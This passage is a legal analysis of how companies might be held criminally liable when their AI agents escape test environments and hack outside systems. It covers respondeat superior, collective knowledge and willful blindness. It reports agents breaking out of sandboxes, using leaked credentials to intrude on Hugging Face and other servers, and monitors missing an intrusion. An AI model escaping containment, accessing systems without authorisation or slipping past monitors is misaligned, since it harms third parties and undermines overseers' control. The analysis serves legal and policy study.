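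The attorney general's office did not say what a company would have to know or intend, and the effect of the proposal depends largely on that. If prosecutors had to prove that the company meant to help with the crime, the law would add little to the existing rule on aiding. With no requirement about its state of mind, a company could be guilty because of one answer among billions. There was no draft bill in September, and CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the legislature would not consider one before its regular session begins in March, unless there is a special session.

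### Objections to attribution

Attribution does not depend on how careful the company was. Suppose one operator tests its agent for months, restricts its permissions and watches it closely, while another does none of this, and each agent breaks into one outside system. If each agent's conduct and aims count as its operator's, both operators are equally guilty. American law already applies this rule to employees, as it did in the case against Hilton. Prosecutors and sentencing judges can consider a company's precautions, but these do not affect the verdict.

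Diamantis regards the breadth of respondeat superior as one of its strengths, because it gives companies a strong reason to supervise. A careful operator's agents should cause fewer incidents, but an operator that runs them often enough can still expect some. Anthropic's July review found about one intrusion for every 47,000 test runs. At that rate, a company would expect around 21 in a million runs. If the company were convicted each time, its convictions would be a poor guide to how blameworthy it was.

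Requiring a pattern would give some protection to a company whose agents run many times, because a few incidents among so many runs look more like accidents than a policy. But a pattern may be impossible to prove when the harm is rare but terrible, or when the developer replaces the agent every few weeks. It can also be unclear what counts as a pattern. A court might reasonably treat the attack on Hugging Face as a single event, even though hundreds of agents joined it, because they were influencing one another.

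The deeper objection is that a software agent may have no state of mind to attribute to the company. When a court applies respondeat superior to an employee, it attributes to the company a state of mind the employee had. With software, it would be creating one from conduct alone. Gervais and Nay answer that courts already infer intent from conduct, and cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952) among their authorities. The facts of that case make it awkward support. Morissette collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them. He said he thought the government had abandoned them, and the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the jury had not been allowed to decide whether he believed this. A thief would have done the same things, so only Morissette's belief could make him innocent.

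A pattern of conduct is therefore good evidence of a state of mind, but it can't always substitute for one. Coscia could testify about what he had meant by his orders, and the jury could believe him or not. If the pattern itself counts as the company's intent, the company can't offer comparable testimony. The counterfactual definition is better in this respect, because further experiments could disprove its claim about why the agent acted. But that reason would still be the agent's, and a legislature would have to decide that a company deserves punishment for it.

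### Punishing the agent itself

A few writers have considered convicting the AI system instead. Abbott and Sarch don't think the idea is incoherent, since the law already punishes companies. A conviction might express society's condemnation on behalf of the victims, and it might deter developers, who would not want to lose a valuable system.

They nevertheless reject convicting software, because a conviction would suggest that the software is a responsible being, which could encourage claims that it also has rights. Most of the benefits can be achieved more easily through civil liability and modest extensions of the criminal law that applies to people. There is also little to punish. Diamantis notes that an algorithm has no body to imprison and no money to pay a fine, and Gervais and Nay add that an agent can reappear in another form. If a court ordered a model deleted, the company that owned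 it would bear the loss, and fining the company would achieve that without putting the software on trial.

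## Collective knowledge: adding up what different employees know

A prosecutor can try to assemble a company's state of mind from what its employees knew, instead of treating the software's state of mind as the company's. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a company knows the sum of what its employees separately know. The doctrine responds to a weakness in respondeat superior, which requires at least one employee to have the whole guilty state of mind. Large companies divide up their work, so there may be no such employee. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), by the US law firm Covington, gives the example of a company that made a false statement to the government. Neither of the employees involved made the statement knowingly and wilfully, so the company may not be guilty.

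### The Bank of New England's cash customer

The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. James McDonough, a regular customer at one of the bank's branches, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984. According to the opinion, he handed a single teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received all the cash together. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

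A wilful failure to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. Prosecutors charged McDonough, the bank and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. The jury acquitted McDonough and both tellers, and convicted the bank on 31 counts. Each count carried a fine of up to $500,000, but the actual fine was far below the maximum.

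The bank argued that the rules had not given it fair warning that several small cheques could make one reportable transaction. The First Circuit disagreed, because the rules defined a transaction as a physical transfer of cash, and McDonough received one transfer on each visit.

The main dispute was over what the trial judge had told the jury about the bank's state of mind. Her instructions gave the jury two ways to find each of two things:

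| What prosecutors had to prove | Through one employee | Through the bank as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The bank knew that it had to report | An employee knew that the duty applied even if the customer used several cheques | Several employees each knew part of the requirement, and the parts added up to the whole |
| The bank wilfully failed to report | An employee wilfully failed to file a report | The failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference" |

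The jurors were to judge indifference by considering how the bank had informed its staff about the law, checked that they followed it and responded to warnings.

The bank objected that it could be convicted merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit replied that companies "compartmentalize knowledge", so the instruction on collective knowledge was "not only proper but necessary". It quoted a 1974 decision about a trucking company, which held that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information. The First Circuit also approved the instruction on indifference, because the Supreme Court had accepted a similar definition of wilfulness for regulatory offences.

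### Which ground carried the verdict

The prosecutors barely needed to add up different employees' knowledge, although the case is famous for it. Both head tellers knew about McDonough's withdrawals and the duty to report. Another teller, Simona Wong, testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable because Murphy had told her. A May 1983 memo to every branch manager and head teller contained instructions to combine a customer's transactions in a day, and an auditor had discussed the same point with Orlandella and Murphy.

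According to the opinion, one teller handled each withdrawal in full, and the instruction on collective knowledge was about combining different employees' knowledge of the law. The account of the case in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) does not match the opinion. In that account, separate tellers cashed the cheques, another employee knew the reporting rule, and the jury acquitted the staff because nobody knew both facts. Those facts would test the doctrine much better than the actual ones.

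Wilfulness was harder to prove. Wong testified that Murphy had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". That might explain one count, but hardly all 31, and the jury acquitted Murphy. Juries do not have to be consistent, but this one more likely relied on flagrant indifference, for which there was plenty of evidence. Employees thought that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected that he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the rules. In August 1984 investigators told the branch that his transactions were reportable. There was still time to report the last one, but the bank did nothing.

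Some critics therefore think the case gives the doctrine little support. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, whom Diamantis cites, argued in 1997 that academics had misread it. Knowledge of the reporting rule, however the jury established it, was not enough to convict the bank. The judge had told the jurors not to convict for accidents or mistakes, so they also had to find that someone had wilfully broken the rule or that the bank as a whole had been indifferent to it.

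The First Circuit also let the jury use the bank's inaction after August 1984 as evidence of its earlier attitude. A developer that learns of one intrusion by its agent and changes nothing could face the same argument about its state of mind before the intrusion.

### What later courts have refused to add up

The fullest judicial criticism came in a civil case, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company (SAIC) was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. It had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly false claims for payment. The trial judge told the jury to treat what all the employees knew as "one collective pool of information",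 and the jury found that SAIC had made 60 false claims and 17 false statements. The trial court entered judgment for about $6.5 million.

The D.C. Circuit set aside the finding of liability under the False Claims Act and ordered a new trial. Under the collective knowledge instruction, the jury could have found that SAIC acted knowingly even if no single employee knew of both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court agreed with another court that the theory pieces together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". It also saw less need for the doctrine under this Act, which defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth.

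The court distinguished *Bank of New England* without saying it was wrong. One ground was that the intent there had depended on specific employees, though this is hard to reconcile with the tellers' acquittals. The court also quoted two of its earlier civil decisions. In *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996), it had said that several employees' negligent acts cannot be combined into a wrongful corporate intent. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009), it had doubted that a company's intent to defraud can be inferred from a contradiction between its public statements and what its employees collectively know.

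A criminal case against Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) went further in the prosecution's favour. One of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, in September 2010 and killed eight people. Prosecutors charged PG&E with knowingly and wilfully violating federal pipeline safety rules. In December 2015 Judge Thelton Henderson, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, accepted that prosecutors could combine what different employees knew. He also accepted that a company with a legal duty to prevent violations can wilfully disregard that duty if its employees' combined knowledge shows that the company failed to carry it out. In 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of five safety violations and of obstructing the accident investigation. The sentence was a $3 million fine and five years' probation.

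That reasoning comes close to constructing wilfulness from separate pieces of knowledge, but it depends on the company having a specific legal duty. One of the rules that PG&E broke required it to gather and integrate the information it had about threats to its pipelines. A company under such a rule breaks the law simply by failing to put the pieces together. If a legislature imposed a similar duty on companies that test agents, prosecutors would have much less need for a general theory of corporate knowledge.

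American courts have sometimes added up employees' knowledge of facts or legal duties, but they have generally refused to find a specific intent, such as an intent to defraud, by combining what individually innocent employees knew. Most of the sceptical opinions come from civil cases, so they do not directly settle what a criminal court should do. But it would be strange to require less proof of fault for a conviction than for a civil penalty. English law has been more restrictive. After the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, Lord Justice Bingham rejected the idea that several people's faults could be added together to make a company guilty of manslaughter.

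### Two narrower versions

Critics of the broad doctrine worry most about honest failures of communication. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* gives the example of an employee at a tax preparation company who unknowingly files returns containing false information. If someone elsewhere in the company knows the relevant facts, the company could be convicted because one department did not talk to another.

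Sarch (2024), in *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine*, would avoid this by limiting the doctrine to cases in which senior managers culpably interfere with the flow of information. Gould's *Courts may permit companies to be convicted of crimes* (2024), a summary from the University of Surrey, gives the example of a company that files a false report with a regulator. Several employees have information that, taken together, would show the report is false, but managers have deliberately kept them from sharing it. Sarch would let a court combine what those employees know and treat the result as the company's state of mind.

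This limit is attractive because it requires someone to have behaved badly. It also covers a case that the ordinary rule on willful blindness may miss. That rule is about people who avoid learning something themselves, but Diamantis points out that an executive who cuts the connection between two departments may be trying to keep other people ignorant. Sarch wrote before June 2026, when England extended its senior manager rule to every offence, but the extension doesn't remove the problem. The rule still requires a senior manager to have committed an offence, and the executive who separated the departments has arranged matters so that nobody fully commits one.

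Diamantis starts from the difference between having information and knowing what follows from it. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has enough information to work out whether the total reaches five dollars, but doesn't know the answer until they add the amounts and get $4.94. Similarly, suppose two tellers at different branches each pay the same customer $5,500, and a third employee knows that the bank must report totals above $10,000. Combining what they know produces three separate facts. Someone still has to notice that the customer is the same and that the total of $11,000 is above $10,000.

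If the law stops at the three facts, the doctrine achieves very little. If it also attributes every conclusion that follows from them, it treats the company as logically omniscient. Diamantis would attribute only conclusions that are close enough to what employees already know, judged by two factors:

- Effort is what it would cost this particular company to set up and run a system that brought the conclusion to an employee's attention.
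- Obviousness is the proportion of similar companies whose systems would have reached the conclusion.

The easier and more obvious a conclusion is, the stronger the case for attributing knowledge of it to the company. Diamantis would require that the conclusion take relatively little effort and that a large majority of comparable companies be able to reach it, so that the test does not become one of mere reasonableness. Experts could testify about both factors, but policymakers or courts would still have to decide how much effort is too much.

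The test covers companies that never deliberately separated their departments but could easily have connected them. This coverage is also a weakness, because failing to make an easy connection is usually called negligence. The effort factor could also reward neglect, because a company with poor internal systems would have to spend more to reach a conclusion and could argue that the conclusion was less accessible to it. The comparison with similar companies limits this advantage, unless the whole industry is careless.

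### Three teams and an agent that gets out

Suppose a developer is about to test an agent. The evaluation team knows the agent sometimes leaves its assigned environment. The network team knows the test network is connected to the internet, but thinks only harmless programs run there. A third team knows neither fact. Its manager assures a government customer in writing that all tests are isolated, and the team then starts the run. The agent gets out and breaks into a hospital's server.

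| Possible charge | State of mind required | What adding up the teams' knowledge supplies |
|---|---|---|
| An invented offence of knowingly testing an escape-prone agent on an open network | Knowledge of both facts | Everything required |
| A false statement to the government | Knowledge that the statement was false, and wilfulness | Knowledge, but wilfulness needs more, such as flagrant indifference |
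| Recklessly causing damage, where such an offence exists | Awareness of a substantial risk, and a decision to disregard it | The facts that create the risk, if a court also attributes the conclusion |
| Unauthorised access under the CFAA | Intent to access a computer without authorisation | Not the intent |

The first charge is the easiest because the two facts the teams know define the offence. On the second charge, the network team's knowledge makes the manager's assurance false, as in Covington's example. The company might still argue that the manager believed the assurance, and a court that followed *Science Applications* would probably be sympathetic.

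Recklessness is harder to establish. The combined facts suggest a serious risk, but someone must recognize that risk and run the agent anyway. The third team ran the agent but was unaware of the risk, so it did not consciously disregard it. To find recklessness, a court would have to combine one team's awareness with another team's decision. Under Sarch's version, it could do so if a senior manager had told the evaluation team not to share its results. Under Diamantis's, it could if a shared incident list would have cost little and most other developers kept one.

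None of this supplies an intent to break in. The evaluation team wanted to measure the agent, the network team wanted a working network, and the third team wanted a test result. Facts known to different people can be combined because each is true and together they imply something further. A court could not assemble an intention to enter the hospital's server in this way, because no team had any part of one.

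If the third team starts hundreds of runs, a prosecutor could argue that the company was practically certain an agent would escape and therefore intended the escape. But a court would have to combine what different employees knew, attribute the conclusion to the company and then treat near-certainty as intent. Even then, the company would have been nearly certain only that an agent would leave its environment, not that it would enter somebody else's computer.

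At OpenAI, one team saw the internet access in May 2026, and responders found the takeover of an internal service before the tests restarted in July. If these facts are added together, the company knew much more about the danger than anyone who knew only one of them. This strengthens an accusation of recklessness, but it does not supply what is missing from a hacking charge.

OpenAI does not describe a manager who kept the teams apart, so Sarch's version would not apply on the published facts. On Diamantis's test, sharing the reports would probably have taken little effort, but it is less clear whether the danger was obvious. Anthropic found its own agents' intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that other developers' systems were not much better. After that summer's disclosures, a developer would find it harder to say that the danger was not obvious.

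The doctrine also normally combines knowledge only within one company. If an engineer at an outside supplier such as Irregular knew that a connection was open, prosecutors would have to show that the supplier was acting as the developer's legal agent before counting that knowledge as the developer's.

### Facts that only a machine has recorded

Respondeat superior and the collective knowledge doctrine both start with what employees know. Neither clearly covers a fact that is only in a log. This limit is important for AI agents because they produce far more records than anyone reads. The OpenAI agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials in May, and that fact may have been only in a log.

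An alert that an employee has read raises no special problem, because the employee knows its contents. If the alert appeared on someone's screen, a jury may infer that the person read it, unless there is convincing evidence that they did not. An unopened alert is better evidence of carelessness than of knowledge. Diamantis's test does not easily change this, because it attributes to the company conclusions that follow from what its employees know, and here no employee may know any of the relevant facts.

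*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) argues for a broader view of corporate knowledge, based on the philosophical theory of extended cognition. That theory holds that a notebook or phone can be part of a person's thinking if the person uses it in the right way. On this view, a company's databases, search tools and AI models are part of how it thinks, so what it knows can include what those systems allow it to find out quickly and reliably.

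The theory is most persuasive when a system acts on what it has stored. Suppose a scheduling agent records in its memory that one network has an open connection, then keeps sending jobs there because they finish faster. No employee has read the note, but the company's operations depend on it, so it would be odd to say the information played no part in what the company did. It would be much less odd to say so of an old log that no person or program ever consulted.

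Counting every log as corporate knowledge would have a large and perhaps unintended effect on hacking cases. During the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent wrote that its access was arguably unauthorised. If the company knew everything in its records, it knew this as soon as the agent wrote it. The rule would therefore attribute the agent's awareness to the company. Diamantis's proposal on algorithms does this openly, but a court should not do it merely because the agent's reasoning was saved. A developer can hold hundreds of millions of transcripts, and treating it as aware of all of them would have little to do with knowledge in the ordinary sense.

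### A metric for corporate knowledge

Perrier proposes a measure of how close a recorded fact is to being known. It scores each method the company could use to establish the fact, such as a keyword search or an AI model that reads documents, based on how long the method takes and how often it goes wrong.

There are three possible kinds of error. The method may fail to find the right records (*r*), misstate what they contain (*g*) or make a mistake when checking the answer (*v*). If these errors are independent, the total error rate is

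*e* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*).

If *T* is the expected time and *R* is a reference time chosen for the context, the score is

*s* = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*R*).

A perfect method scores 1 if it is instant and 0.5 if it takes exactly the reference time. The company's score for the fact is the best score of any method available to it. Under the formula, the company knows the fact if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

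For example, suppose a developer wants to know whether its agents contacted any outside servers last month. It could run a script that lists outside addresses and have an engineer check the results, or it could have an AI model read every transcript. The figures here are invented:

| Method | Time | Errors (*r*, *g*, *v*) | Score if *R* is one day | Score if *R* is one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
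| Script and engineer | 2 hours | 5%, 0%, 2% | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| AI model reads everything | 30 hours | 2%, 10%, 5% | 0.37 | 0.03 |

If the threshold is 0.7 and the court allows a reference time of one day, the script scores 0.86, so the company knows about the contacts. If the court allows only an hour, the company does not know, even though its records, staff and software are the same.

Perrier's own simulation has the same sensitivity. Two imaginary companies searched 62 documents, some of which used euphemisms for wrongdoing, such as "market harmony" for price-fixing. LegacyCorp used a slow keyword search, while ModernCorp used a search based on meaning and had GPT-4 check the results. On two of the four legal questions, the keyword search missed relevant documents, so LegacyCorp scored zero. On the other two, both companies found the right answer, but LegacyCorp took about six seconds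 and scored 0.62 or 0.63, while ModernCorp took about two seconds and scored 0.83.

With the threshold at 0.7, LegacyCorp did not "know" facts that it could find without error in six seconds. The scores imply a reference time of ten seconds. With a reference time of one minute, LegacyCorp would have scored about 0.91, well above the threshold. No court would acquit a company because its search took four seconds longer than a competitor's, so the choice of reference time needs a justification that the formula does not supply.

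The reliability half of the score is more useful. Perrier would have companies test their methods and use a cautious upper bound for each error rate instead of the measured rate. If a tool is wrong in 5 per cent of 200 test cases, one standard formula gives an upper bound of about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With the same error rate in 2,000 cases, the bound falls to about 8 per cent. Records of such tests would help a court decide whether managers had good reason to trust a monitoring system that reported no intrusions.

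Courts would still have to choose the threshold and decide which methods were really available to the company. They would also have to determine whether the errors were independent, since an AI model that misreads a document may make the same mistake when checking its own answer.

Perrier distinguishes actual knowledge, which requires the company to have run the method, from constructive knowledge, which requires that it could and should have run it. The distinction is essential in criminal law because proof that the defendant should have known does not normally satisfy an offence that requires knowledge. The D.C. Circuit objected to the instruction in *Science Applications* on much the same ground, because it thought the instruction allowed liability for "loose constructive knowledge".

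The formula also leaves out the effort of thinking of the question. A search of OpenAI's training records for "Hugging Face" would have been quick and reliable, so it would have scored close to 1 in June 2026, but someone first needed a reason to search for that name. A high score means that the company could easily have found out, which is good evidence of carelessness if the company should have been looking. Whether it is evidence of anything worse depends on what people there already suspected and why they did not look.

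## Willful blindness: choosing not to find out

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, US courts can treat people who avoid confirming a suspicion as if they had known the truth. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil case. The defendant must personally think it highly probable that a fact exists, and must take deliberate action to avoid confirming it.

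### The fryer and the car

SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply a similar one to the American company Sunbeam. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. He didn't find SEB's patent and cleared the design.

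SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement. Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until SEB sued Sunbeam in 1998. But its chief executive, John Sham, was an inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets seldom carry US patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

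The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court thought this test too weak, because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability and indifference requires no effort to avoid the truth. Recklessness and negligence therefore do not amount to willful blindness. The Court said that a willfully blind person "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts".

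Criminal courts have used the doctrine of willful blindness for more than a century. The leading American case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell and a friend marijuana, then offered them $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right". Jewell looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He noticed an empty space in the trunk but did not investigate. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment.

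The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell of knowing possession even if he was unaware of the drugs, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". Nine of the thirteen appeal judges upheld the conviction. They relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". That exception would protect an operator who sincerely but foolishly believed that an agent could not get out of its test environment.

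### What courts still disagree about

*The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022) describes willful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive for not finding out. Courts rarely say how high a "high probability" is. Simons thinks the drafters of the Code meant more than 50 per cent, and doubts that most courts realise this.

Courts also differ on what counts as avoiding the truth. *Global-Tech* seems to require active steps, such as destroying documents or telling someone not to inquire. The Seventh Circuit has also accepted "psychological avoidance", which can mean simply deciding not to ask, though it admits this is hard to distinguish from a lack of curiosity. The First and Eleventh Circuits appear to require that the defendant wanted to escape criminal liability, but the Ninth does not. North Carolina rejects the doctrine.

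Simons thinks the doctrine is justifiable in principle but that courts should narrow it or, preferably, suspend it until research shows they can apply it accurately and consistently.

### Whether not knowing can be as bad as knowing

The usual justification is that a willfully blind person is as culpable as one who knows. Sarch defends a limited version of this claim in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). According to Greenberg's *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch measures culpability by how little regard a person's conduct shows for others' legally protected interests. Someone who suspects an incriminating fact has a duty to make reasonable inquiries before going ahead. A person who culpably ignores this duty can show as little regard for others as someone who knows the fact.

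The word "culpably" allows for good reasons not to investigate. One of Sarch's examples is a landlord who suspects that a tenant is making drugs but would put his family in danger by investigating. An operator might similarly delay reading an agent's logs because they contain patients' records and it needs permission to open them. The operator would have no such excuse if it suspected that the agent was inside a hospital's server and carried on without checking because the project was due the next day.

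Greenberg suggests a simpler explanation, that ignorance excuses people only when it explains what they did. A shopkeeper buys suspiciously cheap trainers for the profit and, for the same reason, doesn't ask where they came from. If he would still have bought them had he known, his ignorance doesn't explain the purchase. Prosecutors could look for evidence that an operator would have kept its agent running even if it had known about the damage, such as its having knowingly done so before.

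Even if willful blindness is as bad as actual knowledge, many statutes apply only to people who act "knowingly". Anthony Kennedy dissented on this ground in *Jewell* as an appeal judge, and again 35 years later as a Supreme Court justice in *Global-Tech*, where he wrote that "judges should not broaden a legislative proscription by analogy". He also thought the doctrine was unnecessary in that case, since a jury may infer actual knowledge from someone's efforts to avoid evidence.

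The majority in *Jewell* replied that this argument assumes the answer, because the dispute is about what "knowingly" means, and that in ordinary speech people know things of which they are less than certain. That reply works well for someone who is nearly sure of a fact, but much less so for someone who thinks it is 55 per cent likely to be true. A legislature can avoid the dispute by writing the rule into the statute. Minnesota's law on environmental crimes, for example, lets prosecutors prove knowledge with evidence that a person took "affirmative steps" to avoid relevant information.

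In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch argues that if equal culpability is what matters, as the courts reason, then some reckless ignorance should also count as knowledge, even without deliberate avoidance. This might cover an operator that leaves alarming logs unread for months. *Global-Tech* rules out this approach for now, and adopting it would stretch the word "knowingly" even further.

### Four ways of not finding out

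Suppose it is an offence to knowingly leave a program running while it destroys other people's data. A neighbouring firm has complained twice that records vanished while the storage agent from the start of this reference was running, and the operator's manager thinks the agent is probably responsible. That belief satisfies the first part of the test. Without the complaints, or something equally suggestive, none of the following choices would be willful blindness.

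**Switching off logging** is the strongest case, because it actively removes the means of finding out. A company may have innocent reasons to do it, since logs cost money to store and may contain private data. The timing and scope of the change would probably show whether the reason was innocent. If the manager switched off logging for this agent alone, two days after the second complaint, a jury could easily infer that the manager wanted to avoid finding out. The change would prove almost nothing if the company had reduced logging on all its systems a month before the first complaint.

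**Keeping logs that nobody reads** is usually just negligence. Someone planning to deny knowledge would be unwise to keep a full record. But if access records showed that the manager opened the logs every morning until the complaints arrived and never again, a court that accepts psychological avoidance as enough could find willful blindness. Telling the staff not to open the logs would be an active step, so it could qualify even on the stricter reading of *Global-Tech*.

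Skipping a test because the result would be awkward shows the bad motive, and cancelling a test that was already scheduled is an active step. The best evidence of the motive would be a message giving that reason. The parallel with the fryer case would be even closer if the operator ran the test without telling the testers about the complaints, then relied on their favourable report. But the imagined offence depends on what the agent is doing to someone's data now, and a test shows only what it tends to do. Cancelling the test would count as blindness only if the test would have revealed what the agent was doing to that data.

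**Lacking the staff to review runs** is the least likely to count as willful blindness, because a company can be short of people without being afraid of what they would find. Budget requests would help to show whether the shortage was real, as would evidence that the company had refused a cheap alternative, since software can now do much of the reading. But automated review also has gaps. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. An operator that relied on such a monitor in good faith would not be willfully blind, but one that chose it because of the gap might be.

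### Why Anthropic's late discovery was not blindness

Anthropic had records of its agents' intrusions for months before anyone there noticed them. The earliest of the three intrusions it announced in July 2026 dated from April. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found all three by the next day. Anthropic admitted that it and its supplier, Irregular, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

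This was a failure of care, but on Anthropic's account it meets neither part of the test. Its staff believed the test environment had no internet access, so they did not think an intrusion was probable. There is also no sign that anyone chose to leave the transcripts unread for fear of what they contained. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction, tells jurors not to find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". Internal messages could change this assessment, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR question its employees.

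Even a determined search can miss things. Anthropic's first review relied on AI agents and overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, so staff found the fourth intrusion only in August, while preparing transcripts for METR. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search then flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to examine more closely, far more than people could have read.

The case for willful blindness would be stronger if Anthropic's managers had responded to OpenAI's news by forbidding anyone to open the old transcripts while the tests continued. But news of an escape at another company might have led them only to suspect that their own agents had done the same, not to believe that they probably had. The first suspicious transcripts would have been much stronger evidence. Even then, willful blindness in July could affect liability only for what the company did from then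 on, not for the April runs, because the state of mind must exist at the time of the act.

### Facts, predictions and purposes

The most important limit on the doctrine for AI agents comes from the Model Penal Code. Its drafters explained, in a comment quoted in *Jewell*, that the rule covers "a matter of existing fact" but not the result of the defendant's conduct, which is still in the future when the defendant acts. Simons reports that courts have not applied willful blindness to results. An operator's suspicions may be of either kind:

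| What the operator suspects | Is it an existing fact? |
|---|---|
| The test network has an open internet connection | Yes |
| The agent is inside another company's server now | Yes |
| This version tends to break out when it gets stuck | Arguably, but few offences ask about it |
| The agent will break into a server tonight | No, it is a prediction |

Willful blindness is more useful against an operator that ignores a suspicious run in progress than against one that starts a risky run. Such an operator may have time to act, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

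What happened in earlier runs is also an existing fact. If an agent breaks out in 2 per cent of runs, any one log is unlikely to record a break-out, but the chance that at least one does is just over half for 35 unread logs and 87 per cent for 100. An operator that knew the rate and refused to open the 100 logs might be willfully blind to the past break-outs. Whether run 101 will go wrong is a prediction, so starting it despite the known rate is better described as reckless.

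Willful blindness also cannot substitute for proof of purpose. One of the charges against Jewell required prosecutors to prove separately that he intended to distribute the drugs. Kennedy doubted that someone could intend to distribute something without knowing that he had it.

Under the CFAA, willful blindness might substitute for knowledge of the facts that made an access unauthorised. Suppose an operator sends its agent into a particular server, strongly suspects that someone else owns it and avoids checking. The operator wants the access and lacks only knowledge of who owns the server. But if the operator never wanted the agent to enter any outside server, refusing to read the logs does not create an intention to access one.

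Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a US law firm's advisory, suggests that willful blindness may matter where a company gives a capable agent vague instructions and avoids asking how it gets results. That is right on the question of what the company knew. But the advisory also suggests that a court might ask whether the intrusion was "sufficiently foreseeable", and foreseeability alone is closer to negligence than to an intent to enter the system.

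Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes two prosecutions that show the difference between knowing about a crime and intending it. In 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that it kept shipping after repeated official warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that they could prove intent. Prosecutors had more success against managers of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, whose staff had edited the advertisements and coached customers on getting them past the site's own rules. An operator that ignores warnings about its agent is more like FedEx, while one that adjusts the agent to help it get into other people's systems is more like Backpage.

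### Why testing can increase legal risk

An operator that runs its agent after a bad test result may be reckless, while one that never tested may be only negligent. The doctrine of willful blindness reduces this advantage of not testing, but only once someone strongly suspects a problem. If a company keeps no logs from the beginning and discourages questions, its employees may never develop that suspicion.

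Logs can also protect a company. Alston & Bird advises clients to keep records of permissions, instructions and security alerts, since these can show what the company intended and which risks it knew about. This is good advice for a careful company, but prosecutors could use the same records to convict a careless one. A company has to decide whether to keep the records before it knows whether they will help or hurt it.

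Several US senators have argued that civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That depends on what triggers the liability. A penalty for causing harm gives a company a reason to look for problems, but a company penalized only for problems it knows about also has a reason to avoid finding them.

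### Rewarding disclosure or requiring tests

One remedy is to treat companies more leniently if they report what they find. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division said it would decline to prosecute a company that promptly reported its own misconduct, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, unless there were aggravating circumstances. This helps a company that has already discovered a crime, but does less to encourage other companies to start looking.

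The reward for disclosure must also outweigh the chance of avoiding a fine by staying silent. Suppose an outsider has a one in ten chance of discovering an intrusion if the company says nothing. Counting only the fine, the company does better by disclosing only if disclosure cuts the fine by more than 90 per cent. The chance of discovery may sometimes be that low, since some of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing.

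A second remedy is to stop prosecutors from using a company's test results against it. Some US states protect environmental audits in this way, usually only if the company promptly corrects the problems it finds. That condition would be essential for AI agents, because without it a company could discover that its agent breaks into other systems, keep running it and hide the best evidence of its recklessness.

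A legal duty to test agents and to keep and review logs would bind even companies that neither of these incentives persuades. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points to a precedent in banking. Congress made it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and in 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure. Under a similar rule, an AI company could not improve its legal position by skipping the tests, because skipping them would itself be an offence.

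Such a duty would also make willful blindness easier to prove. In *United States v. Macias* (2015), which Simons discusses, the Seventh Circuit doubted that failing to ask questions was enough alone, but said it might be where the failure was a "violation of duty". An operator that strongly suspected its agent of damaging other people's data, but didn't read the logs it had a duty to read, would fit that description much better than one with no such duty.

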